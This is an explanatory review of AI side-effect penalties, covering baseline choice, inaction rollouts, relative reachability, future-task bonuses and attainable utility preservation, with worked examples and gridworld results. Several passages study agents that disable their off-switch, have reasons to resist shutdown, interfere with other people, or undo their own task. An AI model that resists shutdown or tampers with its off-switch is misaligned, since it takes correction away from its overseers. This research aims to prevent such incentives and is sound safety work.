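A penalty with the wrong baseline did more harm than no penalty. On the sushi belt, agents without a penalty usually left the dish alone because they gained nothing by touching it. But two of the three penalties that used the starting state as the baseline lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.

The unreachability penalty gives the agent no incentive to interfere in the sushi world, because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum, and taking the dish doesn't reduce it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, DeepMind's summary of this work, compares the result to a penalty on movement. But such a constant penalty would not deter the agent from causing damage either.

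On the vase belt, the undiscounted measures that penalise only losses give no penalty for removing the vase, because the agent can still put it back. The agent therefore has no penalty to offset. However, these measures cover only irreversible changes. A robot could leave every chair in the house upside down without penalty, as long as it was still able to turn them over. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes as well needs the stepwise baseline.

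They designed each of these worlds to expose a particular fault, so a good score shows only that a penalty avoids that fault. They acknowledge that there may be other bad incentives they have not considered.

### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline, however, can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the last step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

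Researchers use inaction rollouts to include such delayed effects. A model simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current state onwards, and does the same from the baseline state. The penalty compares the two simulated futures. When the agent drops the vase, the vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the agent is penalised as soon as it lets go.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later step. For unreachability, their formula amounts to a weighted average of the deviation:

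$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, d\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)};\, {s'}_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ and ${s'}_{t+k}^{(t)}$ are the states that the two simulations reach after $k$ idle steps. If the deviation is 0 until the vase breaks and 1 afterwards, a vase that breaks after two steps adds 0.9² = 0.81 at a discount factor of 0.9. One that breaks after 20 steps adds only 0.12, so this formula gives little weight to damage in the distant future. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which is simpler to compute but misses any damage after that step.

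Turner and colleagues use an off-switch to show how much a delayed effect can matter. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, or it shuts down for good. Suppose the measure is the total reward the agent could get from a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If the penalty compares disabling the switch now with waiting for one step, the difference is only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable the switch on the next step. If the penalty compares disabling the switch with being off, the difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$. Their model-free agent, which had no model to compute rollouts with, failed this test.

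Rollouts require a model that can predict what happens while the agent is idle. They also simulate a future in which the agent never acts again after its current action, which can make safe actions look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the simulation, can't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

### The open door

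Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can miss damage that the agent could easily prevent. Krakovna and colleagues devised the earlier example, in which wind through an open door knocks over a vase, as a case against this baseline. The agent has to open the door to leave for the store, but it could close the door on its way out.

Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever the vase breaks in one simulated future but not in the other. It receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would have stayed whole if it had done nothing. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the vase breaks by default and walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but doesn't remove the first penalty. If the measure penalises every change and not only losses, closing the door adds another penalty of 1, because it alters what would otherwise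 have happened.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Krakovna (under the name Vika, 2020), describes a car with the same problem. The agent has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps moving by default. When a pedestrian appears ahead, the collision is already part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

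The inaction baseline compares the current state with one in which the door was never opened and the vase is whole. The agent is penalised for as long as the vase is broken, so it has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is a form of offsetting, since it undoes something the agent did earlier. Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is bad when it undoes the purpose of the task and good when it undoes only a means to it. Closing the door is therefore good offsetting, because the open door was only a means, whereas offsetting in the other task is bad because it undoes the rescue of the vase, which was that task's purpose. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting.

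They therefore recommend measuring from the start and preventing the bad kind of offsetting through the task reward. On the vase belt, the designer would reward the agent for every step that the vase is whole, instead of once for picking it up. If this reward exceeds the penalty per step, the agent loses more reward by breaking the vase than it saves in penalties. They think it is reasonable to expect this of designers, because it only requires them to specify what the agent should do, rather than the endless list of things it should leave alone.

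Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the agent for keeping its task done. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it accept other damage in order to stay in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no clear point of completion, because the reward arrives gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem. One of their suggestions is to use a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and to stop the agent from undoing those while letting it undo everything else.

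For tasks with occasional rewards, a simpler compromise from the discussion of Vika's post is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns one. This handles both cases. After the rescue, the baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. On the way to the store, no reward arrives until the end, so the baseline still contains the closed door. But if rewards arrive at every step, so do the restarts, and the baseline becomes the stepwise baseline again.

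Naiff and Goel accept some short-term offsetting, such as closing a door, but warn against undoing changes from long ago, since people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, an agent that built a bridge to complete a task could do great harm by removing it ten years later to match a world without the bridge.

### When doing nothing means a crash

The no-op is a sensible default for a cleaning robot that can stop in the middle of a room. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled the coffee anyway. Rollouts don't help, because both simulated futures end in the same crash.

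Lindner and colleagues point out that measuring from the start also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Armstrong and Levinstein's original comparison might do better in this case, because the human would presumably still be driving if nobody had switched the agent on.

One possible fix is a better default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. If designers have to write one for every task, impact measures lose some of the generality that made them attractive. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on Turner's method, still defines impact relative to a baseline action chosen in advance.

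### Chance and chaos

Both inaction baselines also require predicting events that never took place, which is difficult if the world is partly random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself the other nine times. They would like to compare each outcome with what inaction would have led to on that same occasion. They can do this in a simulation by replaying the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it in the real world.

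Lindner and colleagues worry about chaotic systems such as the weather, where any ordinary movement eventually changes a great deal. A measure that cannot distinguish these changes from real damage penalises almost every action. A strong penalty then makes the agent do nothing, while a penalty weak enough to let it work may not prevent serious harm. They suggest returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities, which averages out disturbances that did not come from the agent.

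Satisfying both wishes at once is hard. Suppose the agent stops the person every time and breaks the vase itself on one visit in ten, chosen at random. The probability of a broken vase is still 10%, so comparing only that probability would show no impact, even though the agent interfered with the person and broke vases that would have survived.

### Which changes are the agent's doing

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's wishes. The starting state corresponds to the assumption that, before the agent arrived, people had already arranged things well. Inaction corresponds to the assumption that processes already under way will produce a good result if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline corresponds to the assumption that these processes, including other people's actions, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

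Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues think it only has to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. In the discussion of the post, Vika says that if someone dies while an AI sits undeployed, the death is not part of the AI's impact. That is plausible for an agent that nobody ever switched on, but much less so for one that has already accelerated towards a pedestrian. The stepwise baseline counts both deaths as part of the default.

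A baseline is thus an assumption about which changes count as the agent's doing. Once the door is open, the vase broken by the wind no longer counts against the agent under the stepwise baseline, but it still does under the other two. The baseline doesn't determine how much each change matters. Under all three, a plain count of differences gives the moved box and the crushed box the same score.

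## Measuring damage by the options it removes

A robot can push a moved box back, but it can't restore a crushed one. A better deviation measure might therefore score a change by what the agent can no longer do, rather than by what looks different.

A measure based on lost options would also treat opposite changes differently. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, notes that a distance between two states is symmetric, so it penalises an agent equally for breaking a vase and for stopping one from breaking. Options are not symmetric, because an agent can break a whole vase but can't restore a broken one.

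### Whether the agent can return

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. The state the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. If the agent can get somewhere in ten steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the reachability is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. In the undiscounted version the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

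The unreachability measure is the amount by which the reachability of the baseline state falls short of 1:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

A robot's penalty is 0.096 if it needs ten steps to put the box and itself back where they were, and 1 if it has crushed the box.

Earlier research on safe exploration often required an agent to be able to return to its starting state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports this requirement by proving that keeping the starting state reachable limits how much attainable value the agent can lose under the true objective. For example, if rewards are never negative, an agent that can return in ten steps can still collect everything it could have collected at the start, only ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps at least 90% of the original value for any such objective, including one that nobody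 has written down.

Once the agent can't return to the baseline state, the penalty has reached its maximum of 1, so further damage adds nothing to it. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". If the baseline is the starting state or inaction, a cooking robot that has broken its first egg receives the same penalty whether or not it goes on to smash the plates. The stepwise baseline begins a new comparison at every step, so smashing a plate later adds another 1 to the penalty. But a single sweep of the arm receives the same penalty whether it breaks one plate or a hundred.

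### Counting every state

Relative reachability replaces the question of whether the agent can reach one particular state with an average over all of them:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; R(s'_t; z_i) - R(s_t; z_i)\right)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are all the possible states. For each one, the formula computes its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the current state, counting any gain in reachability as 0. It then averages the results over all $m$ states.

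Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four possible states. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the state where both are whole or the one where only the second is broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5.

The following arithmetic extends the paper's example to three vases and is not in the paper. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are $2^3 = 8$ configurations, ignoring the robot's position. The robot can break vases but not mend them, so at the start, when all three are whole, it can reach all eight.

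| Vases broken | Configurations still reachable | Penalty | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The penalty now rises with the damage, but each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. After $k$ broken vases the penalty is $1 - 1/2^k$, however many vases the room contains, so the tenth adds less than 0.001.

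The "what the hell effect" is therefore weaker but still present. Suppose the penalty strength is 1, the penalty applies once at the end, and every vase the robot breaks saves it time worth 0.2. In a room with three vases, the robot does best to break none. But if its task requires it to break two, it will break the third as well, because the 0.2 it gains is more than the 0.125 added to the penalty. In a room with five vases and no need to break any, the robot will break all five, because it gains 1.0 and the penalty is 0.969.

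Unlike a simple count of options, the formula doesn't let gains offset losses. Suppose that in the room with two vases, the second would have broken by default, but the agent saves it and breaks the first. Two configurations are reachable in either case, but the penalty is 0.25 because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future states. If the agent swapped one object for another and destroyed the first, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty for reduced empowerment wouldn't reflect the loss.

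However, a penalty that ignores gains may not stop an agent from disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues also tested their penalties in Turner and colleagues' off-switch world. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability counted only losses, but not when it also penalised gains. This is probably because a switched-off agent can reach very little, so staying on only adds options. The researchers warn that penalising gains can also hinder changes that people would want.

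### The box in the corner

The box world of Leike and colleagues shows the difference between the two measures. The agent can take a shorter path that traps the box in a corner or a longer path that leaves the box recoverable. Krakovna and colleagues scaled the results so that the longer path scores 1 and the shorter path scores 0.

Agents without a penalty scored 0, as did agents with the unreachability penalty under all three baselines. Agents penalized using relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure scored close to 1 under all three baselines.

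Unreachability failed because the agent cannot return to its exact starting state on either path. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box from where it began. The penalty is therefore at its maximum, just as it is when the box is in the corner. None of the eight penalty strengths the researchers tried made a difference. Relative reachability distinguishes the two paths because pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, which is far more states than pushing it to the right rules out.

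The agent did not need a description of boxes or corners for this. Its program began by treating each state as reachable only from itself. Whenever the agent moved from one state to another, the program recorded that every state that could lead to the first could also lead to every state that could follow from the second. This shortcut assumes that an action always has the same result and that the agent can tell the relevant states apart. If a robot's camera can't detect dirt, a room with a dirty rug and a room with a clean one count as the same state, so dirtying the rug doesn't count as removing any options.

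### Keeping later tasks possible

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects. They suggest that a broken vase matters partly because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it. They treat the current task as the first of two in the same room, without resetting the room in between. The agent doesn't know what the second task will be, but it receives a bonus for being able to do it.

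To estimate the bonus when the current task ends, the agent's program draws a possible later task at random. Each later task consists of reaching one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The program works out how many steps the best policy would need to get there from the current state. If the answer is $n$, the task is worth $\gamma^n$, and if the agent can't get there, the task is worth nothing. The program repeats this for several tasks and averages the results. In full, the bonus is

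$$\text{bonus} = \beta \, D \, (p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of later task $i$, $v_i$ is its value from the current state, and $\beta$ sets the weight of later tasks against the present one. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task is over. At every earlier step it is $1-\gamma$, as if the task had that probability of ending at any moment.

Reaching a single state is a very simple kind of task, but Krakovna and colleagues expect such tasks to cover many more complicated ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that involves both. Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is the special case in which that state is the only possible goal.

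As it stands, this bonus would encourage interference, since an agent could keep more tasks possible by taking a diner's food away. The researchers therefore add a filter. The program works out where the room would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start, and places an imaginary second agent there. Both agents pursue the same later task, and the real one earns credit only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imaginary one needs $n'$, the value of the task is

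$$\gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \min\left(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the imaginary agent needs five steps to do the task. The task is then worth 0.590 to a real agent that also needs five steps, and the same to one that has arranged things so that it needs only three. If the real agent needs eight steps, the value falls to 0.430. If the imaginary agent could never do the task, because the food would be gone by then, the task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does.

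An agent can therefore never earn a larger bonus than it would by doing nothing, so without a task reward it has no incentive to interfere. The proof covers only worlds without chance events. In such worlds, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The relative-reachability penalty for one goal is $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The first term depends only on what happens by default, so the agent can lower the penalty only by increasing the second term, which is the bonus.

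Krakovna and colleagues also changed how they set the weight $\beta$. In the 2018 experiments, they picked the penalty strength that gave the best hidden score. In 2020, they chose the largest $\beta$ at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task. A designer could apply the 2020 rule in an ordinary room because it requires only the visible reward.

### Results in five small worlds

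The researchers compared this method with giving the agent no bonus and with giving it a bonus for being able to return to the start. They used the sushi belt, a room with a vase on the shortest path, the box world, and two puzzles called Soko-coin. In these puzzles, the agent collects two or three coins from a room with the same number of boxes. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. Collected coins disappear, so the task itself requires irreversible steps.

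The experiments compared an exact version of the method, which stores the value of every later task separately, with a version in which a small neural network estimates these values. Both used samples of ten later tasks. The figures below are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer took random actions. The sushi column shows interference, and the others show side effects.

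| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Later tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Later tasks, network, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Later tasks, network, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

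The bonus for returning to the start kept the agent from breaking the vase, since the agent could go around it without doing anything irreversible. The bonus did not help in the box world or the coin puzzles. Collecting the first coin already made the starting state unreachable, so the agent lost no further bonus by trapping boxes.

The exact version with the filter avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run, but the network was less reliable. On the largest puzzle, the network reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04 per episode. The share of side effects that remained grew with the difficulty of the world, from 12% with the single vase to 22% with the box, 27% with two coins and 35% with three. These agents also had an easier test of competence, since the researchers accepted any $\beta$ at which they earned at least 90% of the task reward.

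The average of 0.12 covers 50 separately trained agents, and probably means that about six of them had learned to walk through the vase, rather than that each agent broke it occasionally. The agents had stopped exploring and the room was the same each time, so an agent with a settled policy would break the vase either in every episode or in none. A designer who trains only one agent would therefore want to test it before relying on it.

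Relative reachability and the future-task bonus cover only what the agent could do later. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that this leaves out everyone else. If a robot puts a tool on a shelf that only it can reach, its own options barely change, but other people can no longer use the tool. The agents in the paper instead receive a bonus for the rewards that others can expect to earn afterwards. To use this method, an agent needs some idea of what others might want to achieve. The paper demonstrates the method only in grid worlds.

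### The cost of comparing all states

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states. Twenty breakable vases have about a million configurations, and therefore about $10^{12}$ pairs, even without counting the robot's position. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper that the exact calculation is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world. Krakovna adds that an agent doesn't know all the states when it begins training.

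The 2018 paper suggests using a set of representative states instead of all states. This can work well when the damage affects many goals. In the room with three vases, half of all configurations require any given vase to be whole, so a random sample of ten goals would miss that vase less than one time in a thousand. But if an object matters to only one goal in a hundred, a sample of ten misses it about 90% of the time. The program can draw new samples during training, but the signal is then weak and noisy.

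The harder part is estimating how reachable each goal is. The 2020 network took two states as input, summarised each in five numbers, and combined the summaries into one estimate. It learned from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited. The network needs far less memory than a full table, but if it misestimates an option's value, the agent can lose that option without penalty.

In large worlds, an agent can rarely restore a state exactly. A robot that puts a chair back will leave it a few millimetres from where it was. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving credit for coming close. If the agent can get within a distance $\delta$ of a state and stay there, the undiscounted version counts that state as $e^{-\delta}$ reachable, so an exact match counts as 1 and a distance of 3 counts as about 0.05. But someone has to decide how to measure distance, and a poor choice brings back the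 faults of counting differences. For example, if $\delta$ measures displaced mass, a room with a cracked vase counts as almost the same as a room with a whole one.

### Later attempts at larger scale

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used tiny worlds, so they are weak evidence of what current learning methods could do with the same idea. Later work has improved some of the methods the idea needs. *World Value Functions* (2022) describes agents that learn to reach every achievable goal while learning their task, though only states in which a task can end count as goals. *BeJEPA* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid to reach a given body position, and calculates the value of a goal from learned summaries of the agent's predicted future states. Neither paper is about side effects, but a future-task bonus for a complex robot would require estimates of this kind.

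Other researchers have replaced reachability with something easier to learn. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) derives a penalty from the direction in which events usually run. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on shuffled pairs of observations from the agent's own experience to predict which came first. If the agent can easily undo a change, the observations before and after it appear in either order, so a change is probably irreversible when the network predicts the order with near certainty.

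Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of returning to an earlier state is at most twice the estimated probability that the earlier state follows the later one. If the estimate is 0.01, an agent following the same policy would return at most 2% of the time. A different policy might still find a way back. They also derive a bound that covers other policies, but it is very weak when the way back is long. In one of their puzzles, the agent needs at least 17 moves to undo a push against a wall. For an agent that has four possible moves and acts at random a tenth of the time, the bound guarantees only that the estimate for such a push is above roughly $10^{-28}$, which is zero for practical purposes. The trained network did much better than this guarantee and closely matched the true answers.

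One test of the method used a world where grass turns brown when the agent walks on it, and the only reward is for reaching a goal. An ordinary agent ignored the damage, but one penalized for irreversible steps learned to keep to a stone path. A stricter version rejected any action that looked too hard to reverse. That agent learned more slowly but spoiled no grass at any point in training.

The method also helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels in a set of Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked places. This test is far larger than the coin puzzles, but it does not measure side effects. A trapped box usually makes a Sokoban level impossible to finish, so the task reward already gives the agent a reason to avoid trapping one.

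Because this penalty applies to each irreversible step, it can be as large for a third broken vase as for the first, which isn't true of relative reachability. But it doesn't measure how many options a step removes, so breaking an egg and setting fire to the kitchen could again receive the same penalty. It also has no baseline, so it would presumably penalize the agent even when a diner eats a meal.

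More recent work uses learned reversibility mainly to help agents train without someone resetting the environment. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to detect when an agent has reached a state it can't recover from. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the time-order method for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. It instead estimates from experience whether the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps, and adds a mechanism for undoing mistakes. Like the unreachability measure, these systems assess whether the agent can go back, but not how much else it has lost if it can't.

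## Why preserving random goals can protect an unnamed object

Relative reachability treats every possible state as a goal, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead uses a small set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions the agent isn't asked to pursue. The agent only estimates how well it could do if it pursued each one, and it loses reward when an action changes that estimate.

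Turner and colleagues, who proposed AUP in *Conservative Agency*, generated each of these goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The goals contain no information about vases, boxes or people. Even so, agents that preserved their ability to achieve a handful of them also kept a box recoverable and avoided bumping into a person.

### The penalty and its scale

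The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable value of goal $i$ if the agent first takes action $a$ and then pursues that goal as well as it can. $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is the same quantity if the agent first does nothing for a step. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so gains and losses both add to the penalty. Because the formula compares acting with not acting at the current step, it uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

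The size of this sum depends on how many goals there are and how large their rewards happen to be. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total value that the agent could attain after doing nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then learns from the reward

$$r(s,a) - \beta \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The fraction expresses the change as a share of everything the agent could otherwise attain. If someone multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty and the scale would both grow tenfold and the fraction would stay the same. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward, however, raises the scale but not the penalty, which makes the fraction smaller. A designer can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild reference action, if the agent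 always has one available.

The agent can learn about all the auxiliary goals at the same time, because it can use what it observes after each move to update its estimates for every goal and for its own reward. The penalty depends on these estimates, so it keeps changing early in training. Turner and colleagues prove that it converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

### A vase and four goals

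The following numbers are made up to show how the formula works. The delivery robot has four auxiliary goals and is about to reach the vase.

| Next action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Total | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Step round it | 9.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 26.7 | 1.3 |

Goals 2 and 4 happen to give high rewards in some states where the vase is whole, so breaking it lowers their values by 5 and 3. Goals 1 and 3 give their highest rewards in other states, so their values do not change. Stepping round the vase lowers all four values slightly, because it takes the robot a little further from each goal's high-reward states.

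The scale is 28, so at a strength of 0.67 the scaled penalty is 0.67 × 8/28 = 0.191 for breaking the vase and 0.031 for stepping round it. To compare whole routes, suppose every ordinary step has an unscaled penalty of 1.3, the scale stays at 28, and there is no discounting. The straight route takes four steps, one of which breaks the vase, and the way round takes six.

| Route | Sum of penalties | Cost at strength 0.67 | Reward minus cost |
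|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 8 + 3 × 1.3 = 11.9 | 0.285 | 0.715 |
| Round the vase | 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 | 0.187 | 0.813 |

The robot goes round, although neither its reward nor its penalty contains a term for the vase. But each ordinary step also adds to the total penalty. If the way round took ten steps, its penalties would total 13.0, more than the 11.9 for the straight route, and the robot would break the vase. Increasing the penalty strength would not change this, because it multiplies both totals.

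### The argument in four premises

The example assumes that breaking the vase changes the values of the auxiliary goals. The argument for expecting this in general has four premises:

1. Damage to a protected object lowers the attainable value of the true objective.
2. The attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together.
3. A penalty for changing the values of random goals therefore falls on the damage.
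4. At a suitable penalty strength, the agent still completes its task.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, defend the premise about the true objective with the example of a factory. The true objective might be to assemble widgets without spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. Even if nobody has written this objective down, an agent that breaks the belt reduces the maximum reward it could collect under it. The designers may later correct the reward function, but the belt will already be broken. An agent that only paces the factory floor wastes time but doesn't make a later correction less useful. The premise is more doubtful when damage matters to people but hardly affects what the agent could do.

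Everyday examples also give some support to the idea that values move together. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, notes that someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, though the two activities are unrelated. Spilled paint likewise interferes with every objective that requires a clean floor. Experiments are needed to test whether the values of randomly generated goals also move together.

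### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. Options is the box world, Correction is the off-switch world, and Offset is the conveyor belt with the vase. In Damage, a person paces across the route to the goal. In Interference, a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it.

Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect lowered a hidden score by 2. By default, the agents had 30 random goals, a discount factor of 0.996 and a penalty strength of 0.67. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The AUP planners all used the same learned values for the auxiliary goals, so differences between them reflect the design of the penalty rather than how well each agent had learned.

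| Agent | Difference from full AUP | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Standard | No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | No simulated futures | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
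| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Decrease AUP | Penalises only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | Every state is a goal; penalises only losses; compares with never having acted | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agent passes if it achieves the best possible outcome. In four of the worlds, this means completing the task without the side effect. In Correction, the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

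Only Options and Damage directly test whether a penalty can protect something unnamed while the agent finishes its task. Every agent with a penalty passed both tests, which the standard agent failed. This supports the argument, but only in two very small worlds. The standard agent behaved well in Offset and Interference, so these worlds can only show whether a penalty introduces a new fault.

The table also does not show that random goals work better than relative reachability. Relative reachability failed Correction, which Decrease AUP also failed, and Offset, which Inaction AUP also failed. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that it would pass all five worlds if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. They claim mainly that AUP needs less computation. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability requires 1,000 value functions, one for each goal, while AUP with its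 default settings requires 30.

### How few goals are enough

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of goals and found that about five were enough. The thesis argues that this supports the premise that the values of different goals move together. If they were unrelated, a program would presumably have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one resembled the true objective.

Preserving random goals may work for the same reason as sampling representative states in relative reachability, namely that large damage affects many goals. A far-sighted agent pursuing a random goal would go to the best state it can reach and stay there. If trapping a box puts half of all states out of reach, the chance that five random goals all keep their best state is one in 32.

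None of the random goals has to resemble the true objective. But if the damage removed only one state in a hundred, there would still be about a 74% chance that 30 goals all kept their best states, no matter how much people cared about the lost state.

*Attainable Utility Preservation*, a forum post that goes through the experiments world by world, reports a pattern consistent with this explanation. The Options world had significantly more states than the others, and its results suffered most when the agent had fewer goals. The post expresses doubt that AUP works only by keeping states accessible, partly because a later experiment in a much larger world succeeded with a single auxiliary goal.

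Giving every state its own random reward is also impractical in a large world, because the agent would have to visit a great many states to learn how well it can achieve each goal. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals that the agent has already learned. For example, a robot might first train to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. The designer could then give it a more ambitious task and use the three earlier ones as auxiliary goals. The robot would incur a penalty for anything that affected vases, cleanliness or the widget equipment. This requires much less detail than a list of forbidden acts, but the designer still has to think of vases to choose a goal about them.

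### Objectives that the agent never saw

A more direct test is to write down many possible true objectives, hide them from the agent, and measure how well it could still do at each one. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) ran this test in Options and Damage in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The agent followed its usual policy for ten steps. The experimenters then assumed that it learned the true objective and pursued it perfectly from then on. The score was the discounted reward under the true objective, including the steps before the agent learned it.

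They compared an AUP agent that had 20 random goals with a standard agent on 1,000 random objectives that neither had seen.

| World | Objectives on which AUP scored higher | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 78% | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 49% | 1.22 | −0.03 |

In Options, the results support the premise that the attainable values of different goals rise and fall together. An agent that preserved its ability to achieve one set of random goals usually kept more value for other random goals as well. In Damage, AUP did no better than chance on most objectives, though a few large advantages made the mean positive. The researchers say they are unsure why the two worlds differ. One possible explanation is that the person's pacing changes the state at every step, so an agent can't remain in its favourite state until the person has disappeared. Bumping into the person,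 which makes them disappear, could therefore raise the attainable value of some random goals while lowering that of others.

The researchers also tested an objective representing what the designer wanted, with a reward of 1 for being at the goal and −2 for having caused the side effect. AUP scored higher by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. Both differences are close to 500, the total discounted loss from losing 2 on every step forever at a discount factor of 0.996.

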